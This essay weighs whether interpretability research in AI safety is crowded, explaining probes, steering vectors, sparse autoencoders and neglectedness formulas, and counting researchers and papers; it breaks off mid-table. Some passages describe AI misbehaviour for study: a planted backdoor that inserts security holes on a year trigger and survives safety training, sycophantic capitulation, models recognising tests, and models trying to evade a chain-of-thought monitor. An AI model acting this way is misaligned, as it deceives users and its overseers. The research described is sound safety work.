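# Is interpretability research neglected or crowded? How to weigh it against less obvious work in AI safety

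## The choice and the terms it turns on

Interpretability research explains an AI system's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple connected units that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set up a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. Because they don't write the rules the network follows, they end up with a working network but no explanation of how it works. This matters for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A network may pass a safety test because it is safe or because it has learned to recognise tests, and its answers may look the same in both cases.

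Suppose one more researcher is about to start work in AI safety, or a funder has one more grant to give. The researcher or the grant could go to interpretability or to a problem that fewer people work on. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise investors to make this comparison before any large commitment, by estimating how much the same resources would improve safety elsewhere. Such an estimate has to start from what interpretability researchers do.

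### The basic tools

While a network processes a text, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. These are the intermediate results of the computation. Researchers treat each list as a vector, h, and most of their tools either read h or change it.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect whether they carry some piece of information. Barez and colleagues describe a case from 2024. One team had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector from a few pairs of prompts in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and the answer is either yes or no. They averaged the activations for each answer and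 took the difference:

u = mean(h | yes) − mean(h | no)

For a new input, the product of h and u gives a score, and a high score suggests that the hidden behaviour is active. The examples used to build the detector contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. Even so, the probe's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. But researchers had planted the behaviour, and MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the probe's success to an unusually clear gap between the two kinds of activation. Deception that arose by itself in training might produce a smaller gap. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. Practitioners still like probes. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation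 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations, or subtract from them, to change what the model does. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary medical chatbot. A patient reports having fainted, and the chatbot recommends a hospital. The patient then insists that it was only stress, and the chatbot gives way. To correct this, a developer writes pairs of sentences, one holding to an honest assessment under pressure and the other abandoning it to please the user. The average difference between their activations at a chosen layer is the steering vector, v. While the chatbot writes its reply, the developer replaces h with

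h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push, and the chatbot becomes more likely to stand by its advice. Experiments on real models have changed their readiness to refuse requests in much this way. The effect often weakens, though, on tasks that differ from the examples behind the vector, which is a serious drawback in a product that has to cope with whatever its users type.

Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to know in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rebuilds each h as a sum of "features" from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and feature activity, so only a few features are active at once. The design reflects the idea that a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has units, so a single unit may respond to several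 unrelated things. Barez and colleagues call this idea a hypothesis, but the method can find readable features even where the hypothesis doesn't hold.

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the best-known example. The company's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models and amplified it. The model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The researchers found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so by his figures they had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

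Circuit analysis is the study of how such pieces work together. A circuit is a part of the network's computation, made up of components or features and the connections that carry information between them. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The model therefore identifies the state as an intermediate step instead of recalling the whole answer from memory. Researchers can test this kind of account by interfering with the circuit. If the model relies on the "Texas" feature, suppressing it should spoil the answer. The work is slow, and Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain only a single word or word fragment of output at a time, while the behaviour that worries safety researchers may unfold over many pages.

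Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability research that reverse-engineers a network's internal computation into pieces people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Some researchers take the network apart and ask what each component does, as with sparse autoencoders. Others start with a human concept, such as dishonesty, and look for the component that corresponds to it, as with probes. Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic only once someone has used it to intervene on the model. Interpretability researchers also differ in how much understanding they aim for. Ambitious work seeks a near-complete account of a network, while pragmatic work applies what *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* calls "lightweight interpretability tools" to concrete safety problems.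 The claim that interpretability is crowded may therefore be true of sparse autoencoders but not of probes for use in deployed products.

### Reading the model from outside

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such a model a "reasoning system". A person or a second AI model can read the chain of thought for signs of deception or of a plan that nobody asked for. Companies differ in how much of it they show outsiders. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return the raw text, a summary or neither, while OpenAI shows customers only summaries.

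A model can reach an answer one way and write down a different, more respectable line of reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), however, discusses experiments on tasks that a model could do well only by writing out its reasoning, in which the model struggled to evade a monitor and still do well. This supports trusting the written reasoning on problems too hard for the model to solve without it, but is much weaker evidence for trusting it on easy ones.

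White-box methods read or alter a model's internals. Black-box methods use only its inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis are all white-box. Reading a chain of thought is black-box, even though it can feel like looking inside. Ordinary safety testing is also black-box, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

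The distinction also determines who can do the work. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by their level of access. The company that owns the model is typically the one with white-box access, meaning the weights, training data and training records. A business that runs another company's model has its own logs and prompts but no weights, which the paper calls grey-box access. A regulator called in after an accident may have only the model's observable behaviour. Outsiders can still study the internals of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download.

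Black-box methods are the main alternative to interpretability for the same safety tasks. They are quick, inexpensive, and work on models of any size. But they cannot distinguish between two models that give identical answers through different internal processes, even if one process is sound and the other is likely to fail in new conditions. Much of the disagreement over where the next researcher should go is about how much this weakness matters in practice.

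### Important, promising, and short of people

Arguments about interpretability research often conflate its importance, its promise, and its need for more people. Its importance is how much good it would do if it succeeded, its promise is how likely it is to succeed, and its need for people depends on how much one more person would add to the current work.

Four friends are carrying a piano down a narrow staircase during a house move. The job is important, because the piano is the most valuable thing in the house, and promising, because they are managing it. When a fifth friend arrives, there is nowhere left to grip the piano, and another person on the stairs would be in the way. Nobody is holding the street door open. The fifth friend should do that, even though carrying the piano matters far more.

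Suppose some friends are helping with a house move, and four of them are trying to carry a piano. The total value of their work is everything they achieve together. Its marginal value is the difference one more carrier would make, and a fifth friend deciding where to help needs to know the marginal value. It can be expressed as a formula in terms of a problem's importance, its tractability and how neglected it is. The number of people already helping isn't enough to determine it. If the piano is too heavy for four people, a fifth might get it moving, so the busiest job in the house could also be the one that most needs help.

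Amodei makes all three claims in the same essay. He thinks it unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how very powerful systems work, he would bet on reliable diagnosis of model problems within five to ten years, and he writes of academic and independent researchers that "we need many more". A reader can accept his case for importance and promise and still doubt that the field needs many more researchers. That claim is also the most likely to go out of date, because it depends on how many people work in the field, and he was writing in 2025. Amodei also has an interest in making it, since his company was hiring interpretability researchers and the essay mentions the vacancies.

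Some people in AI safety think interpretability already attracts so many researchers that another would achieve more by working on something less popular. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a prominent 2023 critique by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, describes other approaches as neglected and adds that most safety goals are probably easier to reach without interpretability.

Others hold that most plausible routes to a good outcome with advanced AI depend on tools for seeing inside models. On this view, interpretability can be popular and still be short of people, so its popularity is no reason to leave the field.

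The positions do not directly contradict each other. Segerie mainly questions how promising interpretability research is, though he still calls it commendable. Someone who rejected his doubts entirely could still agree that the next researcher should work on something else, solely because of how many people already work on interpretability.

### Why the answer depends on who is choosing

A student has one career and cannot spread it over six topics. What the student learns matters as well as what they produce. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he entered mechanistic interpretability when it was tiny, and that a newcomer to a fast-growing field can become one of its most experienced people very quickly. That is good advice about young fields, but it may now favour fields other than mechanistic interpretability. The choice also depends on access to computing power. Amodei thinks interpretability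 suits academics and independent researchers because much of it needs little, which is true of probes but less true of the heavier circuit methods. According to Barez and colleagues, one of these methods can take thousands of hours of specialised-chip time on a model with 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models.

A funder can divide its money among several areas, so it doesn't have to choose just one. Barez and colleagues recommend spreading investment across interpretability, behavioural testing, training methods, monitoring and governance. A funder also has to consider what would happen without its grant. If another foundation would have paid for the same interpretability project, the grant's real effect is whatever that foundation does with the money it saves. If a topic has no other funder, a grant may determine whether the work happens at all, provided someone capable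 is willing to do it.

A laboratory that trains its own models can let its interpretability staff examine a new model before release, while equally able outside researchers must usually use open-weight models. One more hire may therefore be very valuable to the laboratory even if the field has plenty of people. Laboratories also have commercial reasons to do this work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a business advantage in industries that will pay for explanations. A student or charitable funder has no reason to consider that advantage.

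## Turning neglectedness into an estimate of marginal value

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to use money and careers to help others, has a standard method for estimating the marginal value of work on a problem. The method uses the problem's importance, its tractability and the number of people already working on it. The funder Coefficient Giving devised the method, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula.

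### A product of three ratios

The formula splits the good that one extra person does into three parts:

good done / extra person =
(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra person)

The first ratio measures importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in effort" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel when the ratios are multiplied, leaving the good done per extra person.

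Suppose a complete solution to some safety problem would be worth 1,000 units of good. A hundred people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 5% of it. Each percent solved is then worth 10 units, each 1% increase in effort solves 0.05% of the problem, and one more person is a 1% increase. One more person therefore adds 10 × 0.05 × 1, or half a unit. If only ten people worked on it and the first two ratios stayed the same, one more person would be a 10% increase and would add 5 units.

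The condition about the first two ratios is strong. It requires ten newcomers to the small field to solve as much of the problem as 100 newcomers to the large one. Whether this holds depends on how returns diminish.

80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness must also describe the same problem. Someone who credits interpretability with the whole value of preventing an AI catastrophe, but counts only interpretability researchers as the effort, will overestimate the value of adding another researcher. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a forum post on back-of-the-envelope calculations with the framework, adds that an approach may be able to solve only a small part of the underlying problem, however many people work on it. This caution applies to interpretability, which is one approach to making AI safe.

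80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, because real problems can differ a thousandfold on a single factor. Two extra points mean ten times as much, and the scores are added together. On this scale, a field of 10 people scores about 2.4 points higher on neglectedness than a field of 150. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or fewer in the total as a close call and is reasonably confident only at four, so a fifteenfold difference in head count would not settle the choice by its standard.

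### How quickly returns diminish

Researchers tend to take the most promising opportunities first, so later arrivals find less worth doing. Let x be the number of people in a field and V(x) the total value of their work. A common assumption is that value grows with the logarithm of x:

V(x) = k log x, so one more person adds about k/x

The constant k combines importance and tractability. Every doubling of the field adds the same value, whether it grows from 10 people to 20 or from 150 to 300. One more person adds k/10 to a field of 10 and k/150 to a field of 150, so the larger field's k must be 15 times the smaller one's for an extra person to add the same value to either.

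Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, reached a very similar formula from another direction. He asked what it is worth to put money into a research problem when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Let B be the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z the total spent so far and t the problem's tractability. An extra dollar is then worth

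tB/z

which is importance times tractability times neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the three factors, and he took their reappearance as some evidence that the framework is robust.

His model also gives tractability a definite meaning:

t = p / log(y/z)

where p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y. Someone who sees an even chance of success after a thousand times the effort so far gets a t of about 0.07. Someone who sees a two-thirds chance after only a hundred times the effort gets about 0.14. The second person is much more optimistic, yet t only doubles, because the logarithm flattens the difference. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, with exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine, and for those that are certainly far off, such as sending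 people to other stars. A critic who doubts that interpretability will ever deliver what safety needs is, in these terms, arguing for a very small p.

When other people are also paying for the work, annual spending replaces z, because an extra dollar brings the solution forward by a fraction of a year. Cotton-Barratt applied this version to nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times as much as it had so far. Dividing 1,000 by 5, multiplying by 0.5 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 100 gives about $22 of benefit per dollar.

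Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* that the logarithm still fits a research field, which contains many problems. His companion post explains why, using a hypothetical field with about equal numbers of problems that take one, ten and a hundred person-years, where harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest problems, the second group takes ten times as much work as the first for the same benefit, and the third takes ten times as much again. Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds the same benefit, which is what a logarithmic curve means.

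The evidence for the law is suggestive. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that science had produced first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while its resources grew exponentially, and logarithmic returns would produce that pattern. Drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar course, although Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that other causes may be involved. Neither case comes from AI safety, and the number of discoveries or drugs is a poor measure of their value.

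He also expected the law to fail at the beginning and end of a field, with higher returns than it predicts at the beginning. As support he cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. Mature fields followed a logarithmic curve and young ones a square-root curve:

V(x) = k√x, so one more person adds about k/(2√x)

Under the square-root curve, a field of 150 needs a k only √15, or about 3.9, times that of a field of 10 to have the same marginal value. Most AI safety fields are young, so this curve may suit them better, though Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well Wagner-Döbler's count measures progress.

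Both curves belong to a larger family, which *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives from how opportunities vary in cost-effectiveness. In this family, one more person adds an amount proportional to k/x^η, where η measures how steeply returns diminish. Returns are logarithmic when η = 1, follow the square root when η = ½, and don't diminish when η = 0. In the example, the larger field's k must be 15^η times the smaller field's for one more person to add as much there. Anyone who calls interpretability too crowded is assuming some value of η, usually without stating it.

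### How many people a field should have

A community should spread out over several fields, even though each individual picks one. 80,000 Hours advises groups to think about the ideal division between fields and which way the current division should shift. If returns are logarithmic, the ideal division has a simple form.

Suppose N people are to divide themselves among several fields. If one more person would add more to field A than to field B, the total rises when somebody moves from B to A. Moving people stops helping only when the marginal value is the same everywhere:

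k₁/x₁ = k₂/x₂ = … = K/N

where K is the sum of all the k's. Rearranging this for any field i gives

xᵢ/N = kᵢ/K

so each field's share of the people should equal its share of the total k. Cotton-Barratt's model for a single funder leads to the same rule for money, since the best total spending on a problem comes out proportional to its benefit times its tractability.

By this rule, a large field is overcrowded only if its share of the researchers exceeds its share of the total k. For example, if 150 of 200 researchers work in one large field and 10 work in each of five small ones, the large field has 75% of the people. If it also has 80% of the total k, it should have 160 people, so it is ten short even though it is fifteen times the size of each of the others. If it has 60% of the k, it should have 120 people, so it has 30 too many. If the small fields split the other 40% equally, each has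 8% of the k, and the next researcher would add twice as much in a small field (8/10) as in the large one (60/150).

Square-root returns reverse the advice. With the same k's, 60 for the large field and 8 for each small one, one more person adds 60/(2√150), or about 2.4, to the large field and 8/(2√10), or about 1.3, to a small one. The large field's k is 7.5 times a small field's, and the two curves give opposite answers for any ratio between 3.9 and 15. Two people who agree on the head counts and on every field's promise could therefore still disagree about where a newcomer should go, because they assume different curves.

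### Fields that are too small

Some work achieves very little until enough people are doing it. A research field may need shared software, a body of earlier results and a few experienced people to train newcomers. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) described finding animal welfare problems that apparently nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first counting their neglect as an advantage. He came to see it as a disadvantage too, because whoever starts first has to do the set-up work and has no earlier work to build on.

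Donny Feng argues that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, rapid growth in the middle and diminishing returns at the end. A simple curve of this kind is

V(x) = k x² / (x² + 50²)

for a field that reaches half of its possible value with 50 people. The table gives the value of one more person under each of the three curves, with a field of 10 people set at 1. Within each column k is the same for every field.

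| People in the field | Logarithmic | Square-root | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.75 |
| 150 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Under the S-shaped curve, a newcomer adds over five times as much to a field of 30 people as to a field of three, but still adds least to the field of 150. The work needed to set up a field is therefore a reason to avoid nearly empty fields, but not a reason to join the biggest one. A hard threshold makes the effect stronger. If a field achieves nothing with fewer than 20 people, the eleventh person adds nothing directly, and joining makes sense only if it helps bring in the other nine.

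Feng's main example is solar power. Renewable energy, mostly solar, attracted a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng thinks further investment remains valuable because it helps build the storage, grid connections and industries that make earlier investment pay off. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) makes a similar argument about political causes, where each additional protester can make a demonstration more powerful. Both arguments depend on later contributions raising the value of earlier ones. That happens in research when people share tools and datasets, but several people can also try the same obvious experiment.

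80,000 Hours regards diminishing returns as the norm and logarithmic returns as the most likely form, which is a reasonable default for choosing between a field of 10 people and one of 150. It accepts that returns may increase at very small scales, though it thinks this is more likely inside an organisation than across a whole problem. A newcomer considering a topic with two people on it should first find out what is missing and whether one more person can supply it.

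A related difficulty arises when nearly all the value comes at the end, as with a vaccine that is useless until it works. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that diminishing returns hardly matter for such problems, because every hour of work up to the breakthrough is equally necessary. This is true if everyone knows how much work the breakthrough will take. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model covers the case where nobody knows this. The solution still arrives all at once, but each extra dollar buys a chance that it comes sooner, and that chance shrinks as failed effort accumulates.

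### Why a field is empty

Neglect alone does not make research valuable. If k is zero, then k/x is zero for every x, so a worthless line of research stays worthless even when only one person pursues it. A problem may be neglected because people overlooked it or because they considered it and decided against working on it. 80,000 Hours notes that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it. Its example is research into the causes of ageing, an enormous problem that very few institutes work on directly, partly because many scientists believe it is extremely hard to solve.

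*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another post from the effective altruism community, works this out with a small model. It splits k into a part that the newcomer can see and a hidden part, u:

marginal value = (visible promise + u) / x

If others choose fields at random, u is unrelated to x, and small fields are better in proportion to how small they are. If others know more than the newcomer and want the same things, they avoid fields where u is low, so a small x suggests a low u. In the extreme case, where everyone is well informed and shares the same values, people move between fields until one more person would add the same amount everywhere. A field's size then predicts nothing about its marginal value, and the empty fields are the ones that weren't worth entering.

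AI safety lies between these extremes. Its researchers largely want the same outcome and read one another's work, so they have probably given unpopular topics some scrutiny. But people also choose topics for reasons unrelated to safety, such as which laboratories are hiring, what a supervisor knows and what a company expects to sell. Amodei's essay shows that the last reason applies to interpretability. The post recommends looking for work that is neglected for this kind of reason, for instance because other people don't value the result, since such neglect isn't evidence that the work is bad.

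Suppose a field of 10 people and a field of 150 look equally promising, but a newcomer suspects that the small one is a dead end and that able people have already found this out. Under logarithmic returns, the small field is still the better choice unless the chance that it is not a dead end is below one in fifteen, or about 7%. Under square-root returns, the threshold is about 26%. A vague worry that others must know something is too weak to bring the chance below 7%, but it could bring it below 26%. If several capable people worked on the topic for years and then left because it wasn't working, that might be enough to bring the chance below either threshold.

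*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models a similar trade-off in the choice of research questions. In the model, a question's novelty affects both how valuable the answer is and how hard it is to find. The benefits therefore don't simply rise with novelty, and the question farthest from existing work isn't necessarily the best one to ask.

### Andrew Critch's ratings

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated ten research areas, including interpretability, on how much they help with existential safety, his term for preventing AI risks comparable to human extinction. He also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. The last two columns multiply his helpfulness score by his neglect score, as a rough imitation of the three-factor formula. Critch did not combine the scores himself.

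| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) | Product 2020 | Product 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability of AI systems | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
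| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 18 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Interpretability would have tied for first place in 2015, with a product of 64. It comes second in 2020 and joint fifth on the forecast for 2030. Its helpfulness score stays the same throughout, so the fall is due entirely to its declining neglect score. Critch expected companies to take up interpretability because it would speed up product development, and he thought he might become less enthusiastic if commercial or military aims came to dominate it. In 2020, though, he called it a "robustly safe and valuable career move" for new AI researchers.

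The ranking is fragile. Critch described his scores as "entirely subjective", and multiplying them assumes that a neglect score of 6 means three times as neglected as a score of 2, which nothing suggests. If his points work more like those of 80,000 Hours, they should be added, and interpretability then comes joint third on the 2030 forecast. Even when the scores are multiplied, raising or lowering the neglect forecast by one point moves interpretability to third or seventh place.

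Multiplying may also count neglect twice. Critch wrote that interpretability contributes to existential safety "on the margin today", so his 8 for helpfulness may already allow for how few people were working on it. This mistake is common with the informal version of the framework. A neglected problem scores higher on importance because nobody has dealt with it, higher on tractability because easy projects remain, and higher again on neglectedness itself. To avoid this, importance should be judged by the value of a full solution and tractability by what a given percentage increase in effort would achieve, so that only neglectedness depends on how many people work on the problem.

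The helpfulness scores also reflect an outlook that many safety researchers don't share. Critch gave research on learning human preferences 1 out of 10 because he expected it mainly to help companies sell products and to hasten the release of powerful systems. He acknowledged that this was not a popular opinion. Someone who thinks the main danger is AI systems that don't do what their developers want would rank the areas differently, even before considering neglect.

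Critch found human-robot interaction particularly hard to score because an area can be neglected by being small in absolute size or by being smaller than it ought to be. Human-robot interaction was an established field, so he would have given it a 3 for 2020 based on absolute size. He raised the score to 4 because he wanted AI research as a whole to move towards the field, which was still far smaller than he thought it should be. He advised readers who hoped to have a large influence by entering a field early to discount the higher score.

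Interpretability could therefore be a large field and still be neglected. The proportional rule compares a field's actual share of people with the share its value would justify.

*Everything is neglected* criticises both senses as guides to giving. Nearly every good cause has less money than it would in an ideal world, so that shortfall doesn't distinguish one cause from another. And any cause looks poor beside a richer one, so an advocate can pick whichever comparison suits their case. The post recommends comparing only the options a donor is choosing between, described as specifically as possible. For a researcher, this might mean comparing a job building probes for deployed models with a job testing models for dangerous behaviour.

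### Objections to the formula

*Against neglectedness* objects to the algebra itself. The intermediate terms cancel, so any quantity could take their place, such as the number of dragons in Westeros. The formula also fails for a problem that nobody works on, because the first person brings an infinite percentage increase. One commenter replied that the terms are meant to cancel, because people can't directly estimate the good done per extra person and find the separate factors easier to judge and compare. The commenter added that the formula suits additions that are small relative to the existing effort, which is the situation most people are in. 80,000 Hours deals with empty fields by assuming that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

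Another commenter found a flaw in measuring tractability by the effect of doubling the effort. In the example, villagers each receive $2,000 in aid. Raising this to $3,000 would add 3 units of wellbeing per person, and raising it to $4,000 would add 5, out of a possible total of 15 from all aid. Doubling the aid solves a third of the problem, and an extra $1,000 is half of a doubling, so the formula gives 15 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 2.5 units, instead of the true 3. The estimate is too low because the formula averages over the whole doubling, while the first extra $1,000 adds more wellbeing than the second.

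The error is usually harmless when comparing fields. Under logarithmic returns, the average value over a doubling is 69% of the marginal value, whatever the size of the field. Under square-root returns, it is 83%. The ranking of the fields stays the same if they all follow one curve, and changes little if they follow different curves of this kind. A field just below a critical mass is an exception, because doubling it may achieve a great deal while adding one person achieves nothing.

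It is harder to settle whether returns to research diminish at all. In the discussion under *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a commenter pointed to evidence of diminishing returns across many fields of science and technology. The post's author replied that it depends on the unit of output. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but a doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds far more transistors. Safety research has no agreed unit of output, so neither measure applies to it directly.

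In a short post on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page, one writer makes a more practical objection, calling neglectedness "a disaster" for effective altruism, with deliberate exaggeration. The writer argues that neglectedness is only a clue to tractability, and that people should look directly at what more work would achieve now. The writer adds that effective altruists have repeatedly found neglected areas within very crowded fields. For example, the world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet one of their funders supported protein design work that later won a Nobel Prize. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft reply from October 2025, argues that many of the critics' complaints apply to loose, intuitive uses of the framework and not to the formula. This is a fair defence of the formula, but most people who call a field crowded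 are using the framework loosely.

The critics also argue that the framework underrates differences between people. *Against neglectedness* holds that a few unusual individuals solve most problems, so it makes more sense to evaluate a person and a cause together than to evaluate causes alone. A member of 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference. 80,000 Hours also estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. If that is roughly right, a researcher with a rare talent for interpretability could do more good there than in a field one-fifteenth the size.

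## Counting how much effort goes into interpretability

To apply the proportional rule to interpretability, a reader needs to know what share of AI safety researchers work on it. Nobody keeps a register of who works on what, so analysts count the staff of known organisations, guess how many people pursue each line of research, or count papers. By recent counts, interpretability makes up between a seventh and a third of technical safety work.

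### Staff at safety organisations

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical safety research. Three had closed by 2025, and he estimates that the other 67 had the equivalent of 604 full-time staff between them, up from his estimate of about 300 in 2022. He counted roughly 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy.

He gives each organisation a category. Adding up his rows for the active organisations produces these totals:

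| Category | FTEs | Share of technical total |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Control (safety measures meant to work even on a hostile model) | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Everything else | 91 | 15% |

Interpretability is therefore the largest category with a definite subject, about fifteen times the size of agent foundations. It makes up 11% of everyone in AI safety, including policy staff.

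McAleese assigns each organisation only one category, which is the weak point of his count. He puts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability, although *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists interpretability as one of the company's 13 safety teams. He puts Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous and OpenAI's 15 under language models, although both companies have interpretability teams. Changing the labels for these three companies can double the interpretability total, from 82 people (14% of the field) if none of their researchers are included to 167 (28%) if all of them are, though both extremes are unrealistic.

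The staffing numbers are also uncertain. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that his revisions kept raising the figures for past years, which suggested he was still finding people he had missed. On that reasoning, the true total could be 50 to 100% higher than the current estimate, or 900 to 1,200 people.

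McAleese also revised his figures because he had added organisations and changed how he estimated past staff numbers. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its current size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. He accepted that this makes the figures for early years too high, and it must also make growth look too slow. His fitted curve has technical staff growing by 21% a year. Going from 300 to 600 people in three years would mean growth of 26% a year, though part of that increase comes from the added organisations. At either rate, the field doubles every three to four years.

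### Estimates for each line of research

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* avoids the labelling problem by estimating staff for each research agenda, meaning a line of work with a common aim and method. One company can then contribute to many agendas. These are some of its estimates:

| Agenda | What people do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models to improve their output | Over 500 |
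| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model in use | Over 100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple white-box tools to specific safety problems | 30–60 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert safety measures | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
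| Hyperstition studies | Study how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour | 1–10 |

Two of these figures come from separate pages of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) and *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025).

Most of the ranges are too wide to rank the agendas. Control, for example, could have 5 people or 50, a difference of two points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale. The reviewers explain that they aren't specialists in most of the agendas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they say they are "off by some additional unknown factor".

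A total for interpretability is also hard to get. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic work as one of more than a dozen white-box agendas, and the same people and papers appear under several headings. For example, the paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* is listed under two agendas. Adding up the estimates would therefore count some researchers twice.

The figure of 500 people for iterative alignment affects interpretability's share more than any of the smaller figures. It covers the teams at most large developers that train a model further after its initial training, and it is close to McAleese's total for the whole technical field, which includes only 15 people at OpenAI. The 500 could be described as safety researchers whom McAleese left out or as product developers whose work happens to make models better behaved, and both descriptions are partly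 true. Interpretability's share falls from 20% to about 11% if they all count as safety researchers, and stays at 20% if none do.

### Counting papers

Paper counts are easier to check than head counts because anyone can look up the papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva mainly studied how little safety research deals with racial harm, but had to sort every safety paper by topic to do so.

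A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A related model then dropped papers in which safety was only a minor part and gave each of the rest one main topic. This left 2,182 safety papers, of which 761, or 35%, were mainly about interpretability.

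Silva reports the trend as shares of each year's safety papers. Multiplying the shares by the yearly totals gives the number of papers:

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
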